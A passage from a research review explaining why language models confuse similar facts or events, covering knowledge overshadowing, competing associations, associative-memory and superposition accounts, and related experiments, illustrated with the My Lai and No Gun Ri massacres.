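The evidence has other limitations. shubhamg's advance plan did not include the messy message. He tried it only after the direct question had failed to reproduce the error, and he labels everything after the pilot as exploratory. Most of the evidence comes from one scene. He also tried 15 other questions about fiction and found one clear failure, in which a model accepted a false statement from the user. All the systematic data comes from one company's models, and the last runs are from late July 2026.

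The results for real people are more relevant to history. In 2023 ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian who had exposed a bribery scandal, as one of the people convicted in it. To test whether newer models would make this mistake, shubhamg wrote five questions designed to lead a model to swap accuser and accused, and three more about other real people. No model swapped anyone's role. He thinks this is because records of real cases repeat the actual fact, whereas people retell a television scene far more often than they rewatch it.

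That is encouraging, but eight questions is a small sample, and the models made other mistakes about real events. When the user stated a documented finding about the wreck of the *Empress of Ireland*, one model disputed it in all five trials, even though it gave the same finding unprompted. On obscure cases, the models sometimes combined parts of real names into invented ones, such as the "Lexington Committee".

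### Tests built on similar pairs

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied the same idea to 2,925 questions about scientists. They took profiles linked to Wikipedia, removed the names, and used a similarity measure to find pairs of people whose profiles were hard to tell apart. Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both people and added one fact that ruled out one of them. The tested model was given the description and had to choose between the two names.

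A model that chooses the wrong scientist credits that person with something true only of the other, so each error is close to a multiple-choice version of a blend. A model that guessed at random would be wrong half the time.

| Model | Wrong, less thinking | Wrong, more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |

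Gemini's rates may be low partly because Gemini wrote the questions. Reasoning for longer before answering helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT slightly and Gemini not at all. When Hu and colleagues pasted both scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight settings made no errors, and the worst made 3.4%. So the models could compare two people well enough when given the facts. But documents cause other mix-ups, particularly when a model gathers them itself as an agent.

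Many of the errors occurred even when the model could state the relevant facts. For every pair of scientists, Hu and colleagues also asked a separate question about the decisive fact for each one. With less thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but in 19% of those cases it still picked the wrong person when it had to choose between the two. Similarly, Opus 4.8 correctly identified who took the lie-detector test until the question came in a confusing form.

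Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the length of their Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. All eight settings erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if models simply favored famous names. GPT-5.2 with more thinking, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% when not. This may be because models know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. That would fit the results for Babyn Yar and for events in rich countries, where familiarity also went with accuracy. These results don't show whether a common fact can still crowd out a rarer one, because a scientist can be famous without having a strong link to the particular prize or university in the description.

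The pairs also help with grading. Hu and colleagues used an automatic checker to judge a small Llama model's answers against the scientists' profiles. On the scale where 50 is chance, the checker scored 81 when it used one profile from the pair and 99 when it contrasted the two. Specifying which other event to look for ought to improve the grading of historical accounts in the same way.

No test of this kind appears to have been published for historical events. Ortu and colleagues wrote their summaries in pairs, but both summaries in a pair describe the same event. The method used for scientists would need little change. Researchers could strip the names from records of massacres, battles or accidents, find the most similar pairs, and ask models for the date, place, death toll and perpetrators of each event. They would then count how many wrong answers match the other event in the pair, and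 correct for chance matches.

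## When a well-known event displaces a lesser-known one

The tests on scientists did not show whether a common fact can crowd out a rarer one. Testing this requires control over how often a model sees each fact during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training open models on data they had built themselves. They found that when a common fact and a rarer one share most of their wording, a model may answer a question about the rarer fact with the common fact's answer. They call this *knowledge overshadowing*.

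### How to measure overshadowing

Consider two sentences for a model to complete:

> The massacre by American soldiers at My Lai took place in the year
>
> The massacre by American soldiers at No Gun Ri took place in the year

The My Lai and No Gun Ri sentences have eleven words in common. These are the *shared tokens*, $X$ (treating each word as one token). The place names are the *distinguishing tokens*, $x_a$ for My Lai and $x_b$ for No Gun Ri, and the right answers are $Y_a$ = 1968 and $Y_b$ = 1950. My Lai overshadows No Gun Ri if the model completes the No Gun Ri sentence much as it would without the place name, and so gives 1968.

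Two properties of the facts should affect how often this happens. *Relative popularity* compares the number of training statements behind each answer, $m$ for the common one and $n$ for the rarer one:

$$P = \frac{m}{n}$$

If the training data had 5,000 statements dating My Lai and 200 dating No Gun Ri (both numbers are invented), $P$ would be 25. *Relative length* compares the whole sentence with the part that identifies the rarer event:

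$$L = \frac{\text{len}(X) + \text{len}(x_b)}{\text{len}(x_b)}$$

For No Gun Ri, the ratio is (11 + 3)/3, or about 4.7. Ten more words of shared background would raise it to 8. Adding "in Korea" after the name would lower it to 3.2, because those two words also help tell the events apart.

The outcome is the *relative hallucination rate*:

$$R = \frac{HR}{RR} = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X, x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid X, x_a)}$$

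The recall rate, $RR$, is how often the model gives 1968 for My Lai, and the hallucination rate, $HR$, is how often it gives 1968 for No Gun Ri. $R$ is $HR$ divided by $RR$, so rates of 38% and 95% give 0.40. Dividing by the recall rate adjusts for common facts that the model never learned properly, since a model that can't date My Lai can't transfer that date to No Gun Ri. Because the researchers choose the wrong answer in advance, few of the errors included in $R$ will be chance matches. But $R$ excludes other mistakes, such as dating No Gun Ri to 1951.

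### Training models on controlled data

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues built statements out of random tokens. A typical set had several common statements that all ended in the same answer, and one rare statement with much the same wording but a different answer. No statement paired the rare wording with the common answer, so a model that made that pairing was not repeating an error in its training data.

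They trained models on such sets with $P$ at 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100, and $R$ rose steadily as $P$ increased. $R$ also rose when they held $P$ at 5 and increased $L$. The ten models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion weights. According to the paper, all ten were trained from scratch, but its appendix describes the work with Llama-2-7b on this data as *fine-tuning*, or further training of an already trained model. Some of the larger models may therefore have started from their released weights.

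The researchers also fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary English, including the dates and places of events. One training example dates a psychologist's research to 2028. The dates were random and all in the future, so the models could not already know them. Their earlier paper, from 2024, gives the fullest results. On the date task, Zhang and colleagues found these values of $R$:

| Model | P = 10 | P = 25 | P = 50 | P = 100 |
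|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

The rates for places were higher, from 60% to 76% at $P$ = 100.

These effects are large, but the tasks differ from the My Lai case. In a sample from the location task, five different events, including one person's discovery of jazz, have the answer "Dubai", and a sixth has the answer "Istanbul". A model that says "Dubai" for the sixth has learned that events in this dataset usually happen in Dubai. My Lai is common in a different sense, because thousands of texts repeat the same facts about one event. The paper's arithmetic task is closer to the My Lai case, since it repeats a single fact ("8 is less than 11") in many wordings to test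 whether it displaces a rarer one ("9.8 is greater than 9.11").

In the sets the paper describes, the number of rare statements stays at one while the number of common statements grows, so the rising error rates can't come from the rare fact appearing fewer times. But they could arise if the model never learned the rare fact, because it would then probably guess the most common answer, and would do so more often as that answer became more common. To show that the model learned the fact and then lost it, researchers would need a second way of asking for it, like the separate questions that Hu and colleagues used for their scientists, but the overshadowing experiments don't report one.

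Real training data gives weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues questioned Olmo-7B, an open model whose training data, Dolma, is public, and counted mentions in that data. When they asked for outstanding male nurses, Olmo listed several soccer players. Female nurses outnumbered male ones in the data by 112,177 mentions to 5,124. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, Olmo answered Albert Einstein. Affirmative statements outnumbered negated ones by only 11,365 to 7,265. The paper's table lists five such cases, none of them about an event. All five are failures, and the table leaves out any questions that Olmo got right despite a similar imbalance.

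### The law and where it must stop

According to Zhang and colleagues, $R$ grows with the logarithm of popularity, length and model size, $S$:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c} \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c} \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

In each formula, the Greek letter sets how steeply $R$ rises, and the constant with the subscript $c$ is the point at which overshadowing begins. Multiplying a quantity by the same factor adds the same amount to $R$, so going from $P$ = 10 to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10.

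Suppose, again with invented values, that $\alpha$ is 0.4, $P_c$ is 1 and the logarithm is to base 10. Then $R$ is 0.4 at $P$ = 10 and 0.8 at $P$ = 100. At $P$ = 1,000 it would be 1.2, which is impossible if the model always dates My Lai correctly, because it would have to give 1968 for No Gun Ri more than 100% of the time. $R$ reaches 1 when $P$ is about 316, so the formula can't hold beyond that. A famous massacre could easily have over 316 times as many mentions as an obscure one.

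The true curve must therefore level off. One simple curve that does so is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + (17/P)^{0.78}}$$

where the constants make it agree with the invented example at 10 and 100:

| P | Logarithmic law | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

Between 10 and 100 the two are hard to tell apart, so a good fit over the tested range doesn't show that the relationship is logarithmic.

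The 2024 results on random tokens already show $R$ leveling off. Under the law, each doubling of $P$ should add the same amount to $R$. For Mistral-7B, doubling $P$ from 25 to 50 added 11.7 points, but doubling from 50 to 100 added only 0.2, because $R$ had reached 100%. On the date task, where rates were lower, $R$ showed no sign of a ceiling. Llama-2-7B gained 8.4 points from one doubling and 11.7 from the next.

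Zhang and colleagues used the trends from random tokens to predict error rates for the fine-tuned models, and report an average relative error of 8%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the actual rate was 50%. This is surprisingly accurate, given that the 2024 rates for Llama-2-7B at $P$ = 10 were 78.5% on random tokens and 45.7% on event dates. Perhaps those two rates differ because of length. Nobody can yet calculate $R$ for My Lai and No Gun Ri, because that would require the constants for a particular model and a count of every way its training data expresses the two dates. The researchers call measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge an open challenge.

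They also offer a theoretical explanation, that overshadowing is a side effect of generalization. A model that has seen many statements with the same pattern learns the pattern and applies it too widely. In support, they derive an upper bound on the model's error on the *common* facts, which shrinks as $m$ and $L$ grow. One of its terms is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Ten times as many common statements make this term about three times smaller. But the bound contains nothing about the rare fact, so it can't show that the rare fact suffers, and it doesn't yield the logarithmic law. An experiment in the 2024 paper supports the idea more directly. Strengthening weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and usually improves generalization, also increased overshadowing.

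### Do larger models overshadow more?

If the law for model size held in general, today's largest models would be affected most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and, in doing so, merge rare facts into common patterns.

The data only weakly support the idea that larger models overshadow more. The fairest comparison is within the Pythia family, whose models differ mainly in size. On random tokens, $R$ averaged 77.3% for the smallest model (160 million weights) and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion), and the three in between were within two points of the smallest. At $P$ = 100 the order reversed, with 95.8% for the smallest and 92.7% for the largest. Larger models did worse overall on the date task, but they came from different families with different training data. GPT-J is twice the size of Phi-2 and overshadowed less at three of the four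 ratios.

In a newer study, Hu and colleagues tested four commercial models on pairs of scientists. Gemini rarely chose the wrong person, and longer reasoning cut DeepSeek's errors by more than two-thirds with no increase in model size. The models did not make more errors when the wrong candidate was more famous.

This doesn't refute the size law, which assumes that popularity and length stay fixed. Hu and colleagues did not vary model size, and they couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data because they had no access to it. But the evidence is a good reason not to use the law to predict that the next, larger model will blend more events. Better training and longer reasoning seem to matter much more than any effect of size seen in the controlled experiments.

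Something like overshadowing persists in recent models. Hu and colleagues describe a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the common association between short distances and walking displaces the fact that the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without extended reasoning. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* gives a similar example from GPT-4o, which gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short. When a longer question described the whole apparatus, it answered 50%, the familiar answer for a cat that starts out alive. The extra text raised $L$ while "dead" remained a single word.

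Hu and colleagues' own theory also starts from frequency, but it assumes that the more frequent association wins when the two candidates rarely appear together in the training data. If they often appear together, the model can learn what tells them apart. The training data probably includes articles that compare the My Lai and No Gun Ri massacres. Those articles might keep a model from confusing the two, or they might strengthen the link between No Gun Ri and 1968. No published experiment seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

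### Competition between associations

Overshadowing treats a question as having one common part and one rare part. A broader account, by Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, allows every group of words in the prompt to make each possible answer more or less likely. They call such a group a *subsequence*, and its words need not be adjacent. Its association with an answer $o$ is

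$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

which is positive if the answer is more likely when the subsequence $s$ is in the prompt. If the subsequences act independently, their effects add up:

$$\log P(o \mid \text{prompt}) = \log P(o) + \sum_{s} \Psi(o, s)$$

When a wrong answer and the right one are equally common overall, a model gives the wrong one if its associations with the text add up to more. In the paper's main example, a model continues a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model writes Elton John, who was not born there. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes Elton John even more likely, because he wrote songs for that film and the "never" does not cancel the association.

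The year of No Gun Ri can be worked out in the same way, with invented numbers:

| Words in the prompt | Association with 1968 | Association with 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| massacre by American soldiers | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| No Gun Ri | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The model strongly associates No Gun Ri with the right year, 1950, but 1968 still comes out $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times as likely. If also mentioning Korea in the prompt adds 1.5 to the total for 1950 and subtracts 0.5 from the total for 1968, the totals become 3.7 and 2.5, and 1950 becomes 3.3 times as likely as 1968. A model can therefore have learned a fact and still get it wrong when the prompt is worded a particular way, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with the lie-detector scene from *Seinfeld*.

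In this account, overshadowing occurs when one strong association outweighs everything else. The sum is a simplification because words in a real sentence are not independent. Sun and colleagues present this part of their work as an intuition rather than a rigorous proof.

The researchers tested whether particular words trigger particular errors. They took prompts that had produced false statements and used a search program to find the words most strongly associated with each statement. They then kept half of each prompt's tokens, replaced the rest in four different ways, and checked whether the same false statement came back. With Llama-70B, it came back 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for the next-best method of choosing the words. The rate was only 29% for biographies, the test category closest to history.

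In one example that is close to a blend, researchers gave GPT-4o a web link to a lesser-known machine-learning paper from 2014 and asked for a summary. The model instead described "Adam", a very famous paper from the same year. It still named "Adam" after the researchers replaced the words around the link with random ones, so a few characters of the link were enough to trigger that answer.

The errors also correspond to patterns in the training data. For Olmo-7B, Sun and colleagues calculated what share of the Dolma documents containing the trigger words also contained the false answer. This share correlated strongly (0.72) with how reliably the trigger produced the error. They also suggest that rare associations stay weak because, in a simplified model of training, the correction to an association is limited by how often the words occur multiplied by how wrong the current prediction is.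 If "No Gun Ri" occurs 25 times less often than "My Lai", its limit is 25 times lower for the same prediction error.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar competition between names inside small models. When a prompt was about the lesser-known Elon Ganor, the words "Elon" and "tech" led the model to Elon Musk. The researchers think a fast route based on association overpowers a slower one that uses the full context, but they call this a testable hypothesis and have not isolated the two routes.

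### Two stored answers inside a model

If two answers compete, it should be possible to find both inside the model. To create such a competition, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of these people had a second biography that differed in only one fact, such as the university they attended. The researchers continued training four small models (1 to 4 billion weights) on the full set, and trained comparison models without the contradictory biographies.

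The researchers then translated the hidden state after each layer into probabilities for the next token. In both versions of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, these probabilities became steadily more concentrated on one answer up to about layer 40. After that, they became almost completely concentrated in the comparison model but spread out again in the model with conflicting facts. The other three models behaved similarly, with the conflict appearing only in the last few layers.

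To test what determines which answer a model gives, Pham and colleagues looked for the attention heads that contributed most to each answer. When they made the heads behind the losing answer five times stronger, the model switched to that answer in 84% to 99% of cases. With real people and events, the rate was only 48% to 78%. They found no single group of heads that resolves all conflicts. Different heads seem to retrieve each answer, and the model gives the answer with the stronger signal.

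This fits with competing associations, but the conflict differs. Pham and colleagues' training data contained both answers for the same person. In the overshadowing experiments, no training statement pairs the rare question with the common answer, which belongs to a different question. Nobody has yet shown that 1950 and 1968 compete in a model's last layers when it is asked about No Gun Ri.

### CoDA, a proposed remedy

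If the model gives too little weight to part of a question, comparing its answers with and without that part should show what those words contribute. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), a method that changes how the model selects the next token and requires no training.

CoDA begins by masking one token of the question at a time. It could also mask a whole name, which makes more sense for "No Gun Ri". In tests with four programs that recognize names, this gave results within about two and a half points of the basic version on the date task.

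Next, CoDA compares the model's probabilities for the full question, $X$, with those for the masked one, $X'$. It considers only plausible answers, those at least 1% as likely as the top one, and calculates for each

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid X)}{p(y \mid X')}$$

A negative value means that the answer becomes more likely when the word is missing, so its support must come from the rest of the question. CoDA combines the negative values with a bonus for answers that are plausible only when the word is present, and uses the total to decide whether the model has neglected the word. Neglected words are hard to detect because masking an unimportant word such as "the" also changes very little. On the date task, the resulting warning was only about 40% accurate, compared with 2% or less for asking the model whether it was confident.

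Once CoDA has identified a neglected word, it ranks the answers by the same log ratio instead of by their probability. Here is how that might work for No Gun Ri, with invented probabilities and each year treated as one token:

| Year | Full question | Name masked | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| 1950 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.61 |

Ordinary decoding would choose 1968, but CoDA chooses 1950 because the name makes that year five times as likely. However, the ratio can also favor an answer to which the model assigns a low probability. For example, if 1953, when the Korean War ended, had a probability of 0.10 with the name and 0.01 without it, its log ratio would be 2.30 and CoDA would choose it.

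The paper's abstract reports gains of 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3% on three tests. These are percentage points of exactly correct answers, each from the model that gained more on that test:

| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| Proverbs with an altered ending | Llama-2-7B | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Passages with an altered answer (NQ-Swap) | Llama-2-7B | 8.5% | 26.8% |
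| Dates of invented events | Llama-2-7B | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Llama-2-7B | 56.0% | 56.3% |

None of the three main tests resembles a question about history. One uses meaningless random tokens. The proverb test asks for a quotation that begins "Actions speak louder than" and ends in "thoughts", and NQ-Swap checks whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training.

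The date task is the closest in form. CoDA's gain of 23.6 points on it also eases the earlier doubt about whether the models had learned the rare facts at all. CoDA adds no information, so in many of the cases it corrected, the model must have had some trace of the right date. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the score by one point. But the events were invented and given random future dates, and the researchers created the imbalance themselves. On TriviaQA, which uses real facts, CoDA made almost no difference.

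The method also helps least where overshadowing is worst. With an earlier version of it, Zhang and colleagues cut Llama-2-7B's error rate on random tokens by 32% at $P$ = 10, but by only 14% at $P$ = 100.

CoDA also depends on the distinguishing words making the right answer more likely. If the model has stored the two massacres in overlapping form, the name "No Gun Ri" might itself raise the probability of 1968. Masking the name would then lower that probability, and CoDA would strengthen the wrong answer.

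## When similar events are stored in overlapping form

A memory small enough to work out by hand shows how the name "No Gun Ri" could itself bring up 1968.

### A memory that adds everything together

A *linear associative memory* keeps all its facts in one grid of numbers, the matrix $W$. Let the vector $k$ stand for an event and $v$ for one of its details, such as the year. To store a fact, multiply each number in $v$ by each number in $k$ and add the results to the grid:

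$$W = \sum_i s_i\, v_i k_i^\top$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of fact $i$. To recall the detail for event $q$, multiply the matrix by that event's vector:

$$W k_q = \sum_i s_i\,(k_i \cdot k_q)\, v_i$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot k_q$ measures the similarity of two event vectors. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The memory therefore returns a mixture of all its stored details, each weighted by its strength and by how similar its event is to the one in the question. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) showed that gradient descent, the usual training method, builds weighted sums of this form in a simplified language model.

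Now give My Lai and No Gun Ri vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.9, and store My Lai's year ten times as strongly. A query for No Gun Ri returns

$$W k_N = 10 \times 0.9 \times v_{1968} + 1 \times 1 \times v_{1950} = 9\,v_{1968} + v_{1950}$$

or nine parts wrong year to one part right. Nothing is wrong with the query, which is No Gun Ri's own vector. A query for My Lai returns 10 parts 1968 to 0.9 parts 1950, so the famous event hardly suffers. This is also the case in which CoDA fails, because the name "No Gun Ri" is what brings up 1968.

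If the vectors for the two years are at right angles, a query about No Gun Ri returns the year of My Lai whenever the strength of My Lai divided by that of No Gun Ri, multiplied by the similarity of the two events, is greater than 1. At a similarity of 0.9, My Lai needs to be only a little more than about 1.1 times as strong. At 0.5 it must be more than twice as strong, and at 0.1 more than ten times. A difference in frequency that does no harm between unrelated events can therefore produce the wrong year when the events are similar.

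A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has to represent far more people, places and events than that, so some of their representations must overlap. Storing more items than there are independent directions is called *superposition*. It causes *interference*, where one fact changes how the model recalls another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the idea to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, and explains that models can limit interference by overlapping features that rarely occur together.

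Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-2-7B's hidden states, typically have a similarity of only about 0.016. One unrelated event therefore adds almost nothing to the answer, although thousands of them add up to background noise. A similarity near 0.9 would have to come from what the events have in common.

### How much of this training can undo

The nine-to-one result depends on simply adding the facts together, which researchers call the Hebbian rule. A better matrix exists for the same two vectors. It links each year only to the part of its event's vector that the other event lacks:

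$$W = \frac{v_{1968}\,(k_M - 0.9\,k_N)^\top + v_{1950}\,(k_N - 0.9\,k_M)^\top}{0.19}$$

This matrix recalls both years perfectly. But the distinguishing parts are small, so the matrix has to amplify them, which also amplifies any noise in the query by up to 3.2 times.

Gradient descent moves toward this solution slowly. Suppose the training data mentions My Lai ten times as often, and training reduces the squared error. The matrix then learns about 60 times as fast along one direction, which is almost exactly My Lai's, as along the other, which it needs to tell No Gun Ri apart. (The ratio would be 10 if the vectors were at right angles, and 19 if they overlapped but the events were equally common.) Until it has learned the slow direction, it outputs 1968 for both events. A blend could therefore be a sign of unfinished learning rather than a full memory.

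The training method may affect how much blending occurs. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that makes each update equally large in every direction. In the example, this would remove much of My Lai's head start. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies how the training method affects the order in which a model learns facts. Neither paper seems to have tested whether Muon reduces blending.

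Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how many facts the best possible matrix can hold. For $p$ facts and vectors of $d$ numbers, the limit for large memories is

$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With vectors of 1,000 numbers, that comes to about 46,500 facts. The Hebbian rule gives right answers high scores on average, but the scores vary so widely that some right answers score below a wrong one. The best matrix instead scores every right answer just above the highest-scoring wrong one. This result makes interference seem a much smaller problem than the worked example does, but it assumes that all facts count equally and that the vectors are random, so no two events are as similar as My Lai and No Gun Ri.

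A language model also has many layers between the question and the answer, and they do more than multiply by a matrix. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) applies the same equations to memories that a model writes while running, and expressly excludes knowledge acquired in training.

### Signal and noise in real models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, applied this reasoning to commercial and open models. In their account, a fact's signal grows with how often its topic appears in the training data, while the noise from all the other overlapping facts shrinks as the model gets larger. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated system checked the 8,913 references that came back. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

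$$\text{quality} = \sigma\big(\alpha \log_{10}(\text{weights}) + \beta \log_{10}(\text{works on the topic}) + \gamma\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74–94% within a single family of models.

Smith and colleagues' explanation fits the data well, but they acknowledge that the data do not rule out others. The results would look much the same if larger models simply learned more and all models learned common topics better. Their account also treats noise as general background interference, whereas a blend requires interference from one particular similar item, and they did not trace wrong details to other papers. Recall did improve with model size, which is another reason to doubt that larger models will blend more events.

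One faulty reference in a smaller study looks more like a blend. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references in computer science. One of them credits Ian Goodfellow and his coauthors with a nonexistent article, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The team published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in that magazine in 2020. A well-known 2013 survey of a different subject, cowritten by Goodfellow's coauthor Yoshua Bengio, has the same subtitle as the nonexistent article.

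All of these papers are heavily cited, so a lack of training data is an unlikely cause. Niimi suggests that similar memories merged, but bases this on a single case and calls it a conceptual analogy, not a proof.

GPT-4.1 may simply have copied the year in the same reference from Niimi's prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 already filled in. The model wrongly dated the article to 2023, and it made the same mistake in the three other references that Niimi prints as typical errors. Niimi thinks the model instead estimated when each field was most active.

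### Event vectors made of details

The linear memory gives each event an arbitrary vector and keeps the facts in the matrix. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) analyzes recall under this setup, using fixed random vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues let their models adjust the vectors during training and found that the facts moved into the vectors.

They trained one-layer models on 4,096 made-up subjects, each with one attribute for each of up to 16 relations. The vector for subject $x$ came to resemble a sum of its attributes' vectors:

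$$s_x \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} B_r\, a_r(x)$$

Here $a_r(x)$ is the vector for the subject's attribute under relation $r$, and the matrix $B_r$ places it in a part of the space reserved for that relation. In such a model, the vector for No Gun Ri would contain 1950, South Korea and the 7th Cavalry. If the question were about the year, the MLP layer would let through the part for years and suppress the rest.

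Several tests support this description. Using a simple linear formula, the researchers could recover each attribute from the subject's vector almost perfectly. When they changed one attribute in the vector, the model's answer about that attribute changed and its other answers mostly stayed the same. They then froze the MLP layer, replaced all the facts with new ones and calculated new subject vectors to match. The model got many of the new facts right without further training, so its MLP layer must have learned a general way of selecting attributes rather than a list of facts.

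This form of storage is very compact. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, vectors of

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

numbers are enough. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations that is 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. Trained models needed far fewer, reaching perfect recall with 128 numbers, but the requirement grew with $R \log N$ as the theory predicts. Models with fixed random vectors needed 512.

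If real models store events like this, similar vectors are less of a problem than they are in the linear memory. Suppose each massacre's vector is the sum of five attribute vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, and the two events share three of them. Their similarity is then 0.6. But the shared part contains only details that are true of both events, such as the nationality of the soldiers, and the years are in the part that differs. The model will answer correctly as long as it can select the right part.

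### What goes wrong when space runs out

If the vectors are too short, the attributes have to share space and the model retrieves a mixture. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models in this condition, with 16 relations, and classified every error:

| Subject vectors | Accuracy | Errors: right subject, wrong relation | Errors: right relation, nearby subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 24 numbers | 6% | 78% | 3.2% |
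| Learned, 32 numbers | 13% | 81% | 3.0% |
| Learned, 48 numbers | 59% | 84% | 2.7% |
| Fixed, 256 numbers | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Random guessing | – | 0.37% | 0.24% |

A blend would fall in the last column, since it gives My Lai's year for No Gun Ri. With learned vectors, these errors were more than ten times as common as expected by chance, but made up only about 3% of all errors. In 78–84% of errors, the model had the right subject but gave one of its other attributes, like answering "the 7th Cavalry" when asked for the year of No Gun Ri. This is direct evidence against the simple explanation that crowded storage leads a model to confuse one event with a neighboring one.

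However, the experiment gave blends little chance to occur. No two subjects had the same attribute for the same relation, so the data could not include two massacres by the same army. All the facts were equally common, so no event was better known than similar ones. Every relation also drew its answers from the same pool of 4,096, so the question gave no clue to the kind of answer needed. In ordinary language, a phrase like "in the year" shows that the answer is a date and not a cavalry regiment, which should prevent most of the errors that dominated in this experiment.

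Some errors would remain where an event has two details of the same kind. A model might date My Lai to 1969, when the public learned of it, or give the death toll as 22, the number of murders Calley was convicted of. Both numbers belong to My Lai, so neither error is a blend of separate events. A checker could still mistake another event from 1969 for the source of the date, because so much else happened that year.

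Ravfogel and colleagues compare their models' confusions to hallucinations in large language models, but leave that connection for future work. They also looked for the same kind of storage in pretrained models. In three of them, a linear formula applied to the subject's hidden state picked out the first token of the right answer for 53–55% of the facts the model knew, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The details can therefore often be read with a linear formula, but the test doesn't show that the models use them that way, and none of its categories was historical events.

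### Questions with several steps

The same theory suggests why writing out its reasoning can help a model. Answering "Who is the mother of the wife of $x$?" takes two lookups, one for the wife and one for her mother. To answer in one step, a model might need a vector for $x$ that already contains the attributes of everyone connected to $x$.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer model can answer questions with any number of lookups, $k$, if it writes down each intermediate answer. Its vectors then need to grow in length only as $R \log N + k$, because the model can look up the wife's vector once it has written her name. Their designs for answering directly need either an MLP layer whose width grows as $N \times R$ or vectors whose length grows as $R^k \log N$. With 16 relations and four lookups, $R^k$ is 65,536. They also proved a lower limit on the size of any model that answers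 directly, which shows these designs are close to the best possible.

Small trained models behaved as the theorem predicts. With 2,048 subjects, they answered four-step questions almost perfectly when they wrote out the steps, but did much worse when they didn't. However, their training data included the correct intermediate answers, which a model reasoning about history may not have.

The theorem offers no advantage for a single lookup, such as the year of No Gun Ri. But choosing between two candidates means looking up facts about both, so the theorem may help explain why longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek so much with Hu and colleagues' pairs of scientists.

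### Do facts with many neighbors fare worse?

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, report what looks like strong evidence of interference in a pretrained model. They asked Qwen2.5-7B 14,267 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset, without giving it any documents to consult. For each question, they counted its neighbors, which are Wikipedia sentences with a similar meaning.

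| Neighbors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 1.000 |
| 50–200 | 0.257 |
| 200–500 | 0.170 |
| More than 1,000 | 0.113 |

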